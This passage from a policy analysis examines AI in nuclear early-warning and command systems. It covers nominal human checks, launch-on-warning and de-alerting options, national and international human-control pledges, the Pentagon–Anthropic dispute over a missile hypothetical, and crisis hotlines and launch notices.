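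The Federation of American Scientists makes a more specific proposal for the United States. Five defence and nuclear bodies would write a standard method for assessing the risks of AI, with stricter oversight where a failure could cause escalation. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. STRATCOM understands the work best, but it would be judging systems it wants to use. An independent fail-safe review could check those judgements, so the two proposals complement each other.

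Outside reviewers can identify a weakness years before anyone repairs it, as happened at NORAD. GAO had published three reports on problems with NORAD's computer programme by March 1980, and the chip still failed that summer. GAO had also been calling for better electrical power at NORAD's mountain headquarters since 1978, but in September 1985 it found that the main command centre still lacked a power supply that would keep running through an outage. A review therefore needs deadlines and an official who must answer for missing them.

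### When a human check is only nominal

The Nuclear Threat Initiative questions what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments or have no time to do anything else. A person's approval adds protection only if that person could disagree with the AI's assessment and act on that disagreement in time.

Operators can run short of time because there are many alerts, as well as because missiles are fast. Based on the monthly total given earlier, American satellite staff handle a potential missile event every six or seven minutes on average. If one person had to approve the software's assessment of each event, they would have little time to examine any of them closely. Filtering can help, as long as someone regularly checks what the filter discards.

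A lack of independent information is harder to notice, because the officer may still look at a screen and press a button. Testers could detect the problem by comparing officers' responses to true and false alerts. If officers approve 98 per cent of both, or reject 98 per cent of both, their decisions don't help distinguish real alerts from false ones.

Even officers with enough time and information may fear the consequences of doubting the machine. STRATCOM's instruction calls missing a missile event a "mission failure", but reporting one that did not happen a "false report". Treating a miss as the worse error may suit a detection crew, whose reports other people will check, but it would be dangerous in the last person to review a warning. Praising an official for removing slow security measures, as happened in China, could have a similar effect. The European Leadership Network would instead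 hold people responsible for errors caused by relying too much on technology. A fair rule would judge officers by the information they had at the time, whether they trusted the machine or doubted it.

Procedures can discourage doubt as well. Hart and Goldwater considered checklists very useful under the stress of a real attack but asked whether any checklist could cover every situation. Staff would find it easier to raise doubts if the procedure let them report that the evidence did not fit.

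Officers who doubt warnings too much may dismiss a real attack. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* warns that watch officers tend to think a surprise attack unlikely and to look for harmless explanations, which an adversary could supply through false information. Exercises therefore need to test whether officers accept warnings of simulated attacks, as well as whether they reject false alarms.

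## Delays, human-control rules and contacts between states

Checking a warning takes time, and how much time leaders have depends mainly on what they could lose by waiting. Two of these risks exist whatever software the warning system uses. Missiles in silos cannot move, and adversaries know where they are, so a first strike could destroy them. A first strike could also kill the leaders who would order retaliation, or cut them off from their forces.

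Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time because it finds patterns faster than people do, although it could also add false alarms. In Blair's timetable, satellites detect a launch in the first minute and the president's briefing starts at about minute 9, so even instant software would save only about eight minutes, all before the ground radars had confirmed the attack. A president willing to lose the silos could wait much longer, for as long as an order could still reach the surviving forces.

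### Ways to lengthen the clock

The simplest change would be for a president to rule out launch on warning. The main military objection is that an attack would then destroy many missiles on the ground, but by Montoya and Kemp's figures, the United States would lose only 14 to 21 per cent of the warheads on its silo-based missiles and submarines by waiting.

Another objection is that the rule might tempt an adversary to attack, but a president could adopt it without announcing it. An unannounced rule would still prevent a mistaken American launch, though it would not reassure Russia or China. Supporters of silos add that an attacker would have to use hundreds of warheads on them, but this is true whether or not the missiles launch on warning. Official policy is already fairly close to this proposal. The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* said that the United States kept the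 ability to launch under attack but did not rely on it for a credible response.

A stricter version would allow retaliation only after a confirmed nuclear explosion, which sensors on American navigation satellites can detect. The main objection is the risk of decapitation. Delayed orders and airborne command posts are meant to reduce that risk, but nobody can test them in a real attack. The explosion might also be an accident or a limited strike, a problem that also applies to Perimeter, but a leader with secure forces could spend hours or days investigating.

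Both of these are policies, which a frightened president could abandon in seconds. Taking missiles off high alert creates a physical delay. Technicians could lock a safety switch in each silo or store the warheads separately, and someone would have to visit every silo before the missiles could be launched. In Barrett and colleagues' model, lowering alert levels half the time cut the median risk of inadvertent war by at least 40 per cent.

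Critics reply that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. That temptation is strong only if striking first could disarm the other side, which submarines at sea should prevent. Verification is a harder problem, because one country cannot easily see whether another has reversed the change. Leaders have taken missiles off alert without verification before. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush did so with 450 missiles, and about a week later the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did the same with roughly 500. But the American missiles were already due for dismantling, so the United States gave up little.

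All three proposals depend on submarines. Shanahan warns that AI might one day locate them reliably, which would give states more reason to strike first. If the United States could no longer count on its submarines, waiting would mean losing half to three-quarters of the missile warheads it had left, and the case for launching early would be much stronger.

Nuclear-armed submarines give the state that owns them more time to decide whether to launch, but they leave a rival less time if they patrol near its coast. In Barrett and colleagues' model, keeping submarines farther away reduced the median risk of inadvertent nuclear war more than lowering alert levels did.

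American law makes it difficult to give up all missile silos. From 2017, Congress required at least 400 deployed land-based missiles through a provision it renewed every year. Several of these annual provisions also barred spending on lowering the missiles' alert level. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the defence act signed in December 2025 made the 400-missile minimum permanent and added a minimum of 450 launch facilities. A president could still rule out launching on warning without violating either minimum.

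Waiting would be riskier for Russia and China than for the United States. Russia keeps a larger share of its warheads on land-based missiles, and China has a smaller arsenal. The American figures therefore do not show that either country could safely adopt the same policy.

### What the human-control pledges say

Governments have found it easier to promise that a person will decide than to give that person more time. In the transcript of ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials describe how the first such promise came about. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested in mid-2021 that the United States rule out using AI for nuclear decisions. Defence officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would use AI that way. McGuire thinks the language got into the 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* almost because those officials had more pressing concerns.

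The review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch itself, since a missile warning informs the decision. But the review did not specify which actions are critical or what the human has to do.

Britain and France made similar commitments later that year. Shanahan notes that the three countries' joint paper did not mention AI. The State Department also put nearly the same sentence into a draft of its international declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

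The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 was narrower. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) quotes the White House as saying that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary included the same point. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that getting one sentence into both governments' accounts was a success, but that the sentence was not an agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise says the statement was not a formal agreement.

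A month later Congress put a version into law. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checking that an order is genuine and requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The section sets out no penalties or inspections, and it supports using AI to strengthen early-warning networks.

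In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer rule in a draft defence act for 2027, which would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. It would also create a record of failures and near misses in military AI, which could supply some of the missing error counts if it covered warning systems.

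The House committee's version is less specific and gives the Pentagon more discretion. The full House passed its bill 216 to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Liang was unsure whether the Senate language would become law. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its main directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not clearly define them.

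The broadest text is the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Its preamble expresses concern about shorter response times and about false outputs from AI.

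The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every other nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so this one places no new obligation on the states whose behaviour it is meant to change.

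The four states' votes do not show that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Three of them had already promised human control in their own policies. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats objected to a companion resolution because they feared a global system for controlling AI. A similar concern may explain the American vote on this resolution.

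### What the pledges leave uncovered

| Text | What people must control | Detection, assessment and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| American policy, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Covered if the step counts as critical |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| Defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Not covered directly; welcomes AI in early warning |
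| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command systems as a whole | Covered if warning counts as part of the command system; not binding |
| Senate draft for 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Not covered by the nuclear ban |

Suppose software detects a launch, estimates a 95 per cent chance that it is an attack and recommends a response, which the president has two minutes to approve. This arrangement would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, but Tao's experiment with misleading AI advice suggests that it would not guarantee a sound decision.

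The gap is partly deliberate. McGuire told ChinaTalk that keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether would be "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve detection and early warning. His case is good for detection, since satellite staff have to dismiss thousands of false tracks a month, but weaker for assessment and recommendation, where a wrong answer could directly influence what a leader believes.

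A rule for these earlier steps would have to govern how people use AI, since a ban would also give up its benefits. Shanahan suggests requiring officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure takes little time, and it would have let commanders know that generative AI was used in the report on the Chinese ship, which they needed to know. But with disclosure alone, a president would not know how much to discount the assessment.

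No state can easily check whether another keeps its pledge. Analysts can count silos in satellite images, but they can't see whether an officer examined the data or only pressed a button. Governments also keep their use of AI in nuclear systems secret, partly because a rival who understood the software could look for ways to deceive it. A pledge may still be useful within a government, because officials can cite it when they object to a new system.

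### The Pentagon's missile question to Anthropic

The argument for letting machines act quickly came up in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted its contracts to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, first reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had put a hypothetical to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. Albergotti places the exchange in early December 2025 and describes hypersonic missiles, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*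 (2026), a Washington Post report, places it in January and describes an intercontinental ballistic missile.

The two sides also disagree about how Amodei answered. A defence official said he had replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. If the spokesperson is right, the two sides agreed about the hypothetical case and disputed who should set the limits in other cases.

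Speed is a strong argument for preparing missile defences in advance, because nobody could negotiate permission while a missile was in flight. But permission can be settled beforehand with a person still approving the shot. The hypothetical also does not show that a language model is the right tool for this job, since Patriot has been able to fire automatically for decades without one. A source told CBS News that Claude was not reliable enough to avoid potentially lethal mistakes, including unintended escalation, without human judgement.

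The argument does not apply to nuclear retaliation, which cannot stop missiles already in flight. The Pentagon told the Post that a human would remain in the loop for all decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons, and that it was not considering giving AI that decision. This statement was narrower than the 2022 policy because it did not mention the actions that inform the decision. But it was a reply to a newspaper, so the omission may not mean the policy has changed.

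### Negotiations in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and its members review it about every five years. The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the latest failure largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme.

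AI did not cause the review conference to fail, and a successful conference would not have produced a rule on AI. Earlier drafts included language on AI in nuclear command. InDepthNews reports that only Russia opposed this language and that the final draft omitted it. Flatoff and Kimball also describe the five nuclear-armed members working together to remove specific commitments. The next review conference is in 2031.

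Talks between the United States and China have moved faster. Beijing confirmed in May that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the two countries agreed on a separate communication channel for serious AI incidents, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

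The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Such an agreement would cover far more than the 2024 statement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Without an agreed text, the two governments could easily disagree about whether a decision to raise readiness counts as a major military action.

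Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi the same day for the three countries' first summit. Their declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February.

States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for a rule on human control. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that in December, 75 countries at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to remain under full human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

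### Hotlines, launch notices and shared data

States can also help each other interpret an alert. Under a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow must notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. They can use the hotline they set up in 1963, after messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It carries written messages, which are harder to misunderstand than a hurried phone call but take time to write and translate. An exchange could easily use up the two to seven minutes a president might have after radar confirmation.

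A reply is more informative if an attacker would be unlikely to send the same one. A bare denial should barely change the estimated probability of an attack, because a government would deny a surprise attack whether or not it had launched one. A statement that one missile has been fired and will land in a specified part of the ocean is more useful, because radar can check it within minutes. A hotline may be most helpful in stopping two rivals from repeatedly raising their alert levels in response to each other, for example by letting one explain why its bombers have just taken off.

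A hotline also works only if both sides use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan complained that it had received no warning, although the two militaries had a hotline. India acknowledged the accident two days later. Neither incident led to fighting.

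Notice of a missile test avoids some of these problems because it arrives before the alert. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to give the date, launch area and target area. Officers can then compare a new track with the notice. A government could use a false notice as cover for one missile, but hardly for a mass attack.

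The weak point of launch notices is delivery. In 1995, notice of a Norwegian rocket launch did not reach the Russian radar crew. Automation could help at little risk by sending each notice straight to the screens of the people on duty. The 1988 launch-notification agreement is separate from New START and did not end with it. When Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. China has no equivalent agreement with the United States and has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary international arrangement for announcing launches. This gap matters because China reportedly gave little notice of its submarine-launched missile test in July 2026.

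If states shared warning data, each could see whether the other's sensors had detected the same launch. American and Russian officers did this for a few weeks around New Year 2000, working side by side in Colorado in case the date change caused computer failures. In June 2000 their governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow. Arguments over taxes and legal liability delayed it, relations worsened, and it never opened.

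Shared data would be most useful when one side's equipment had failed. If a Russian satellite mistook sunlight for missiles, an American feed showing no launch would give Russian officers reason to doubt the warning. They could not rely on the feed completely, because an attacker could send accurate data for years and falsify it on the day of the attack, but it could justify waiting for their own radars.

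Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for all three countries at the Shenzhen summit, but the leaders announced no agreement on one. The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents is further along. It could help if one side's software had visibly malfunctioned and the other side needed an explanation. It would have been much less useful with the Chinese ship, because the Americans did not know until the last moment that they had an AI incident to report.
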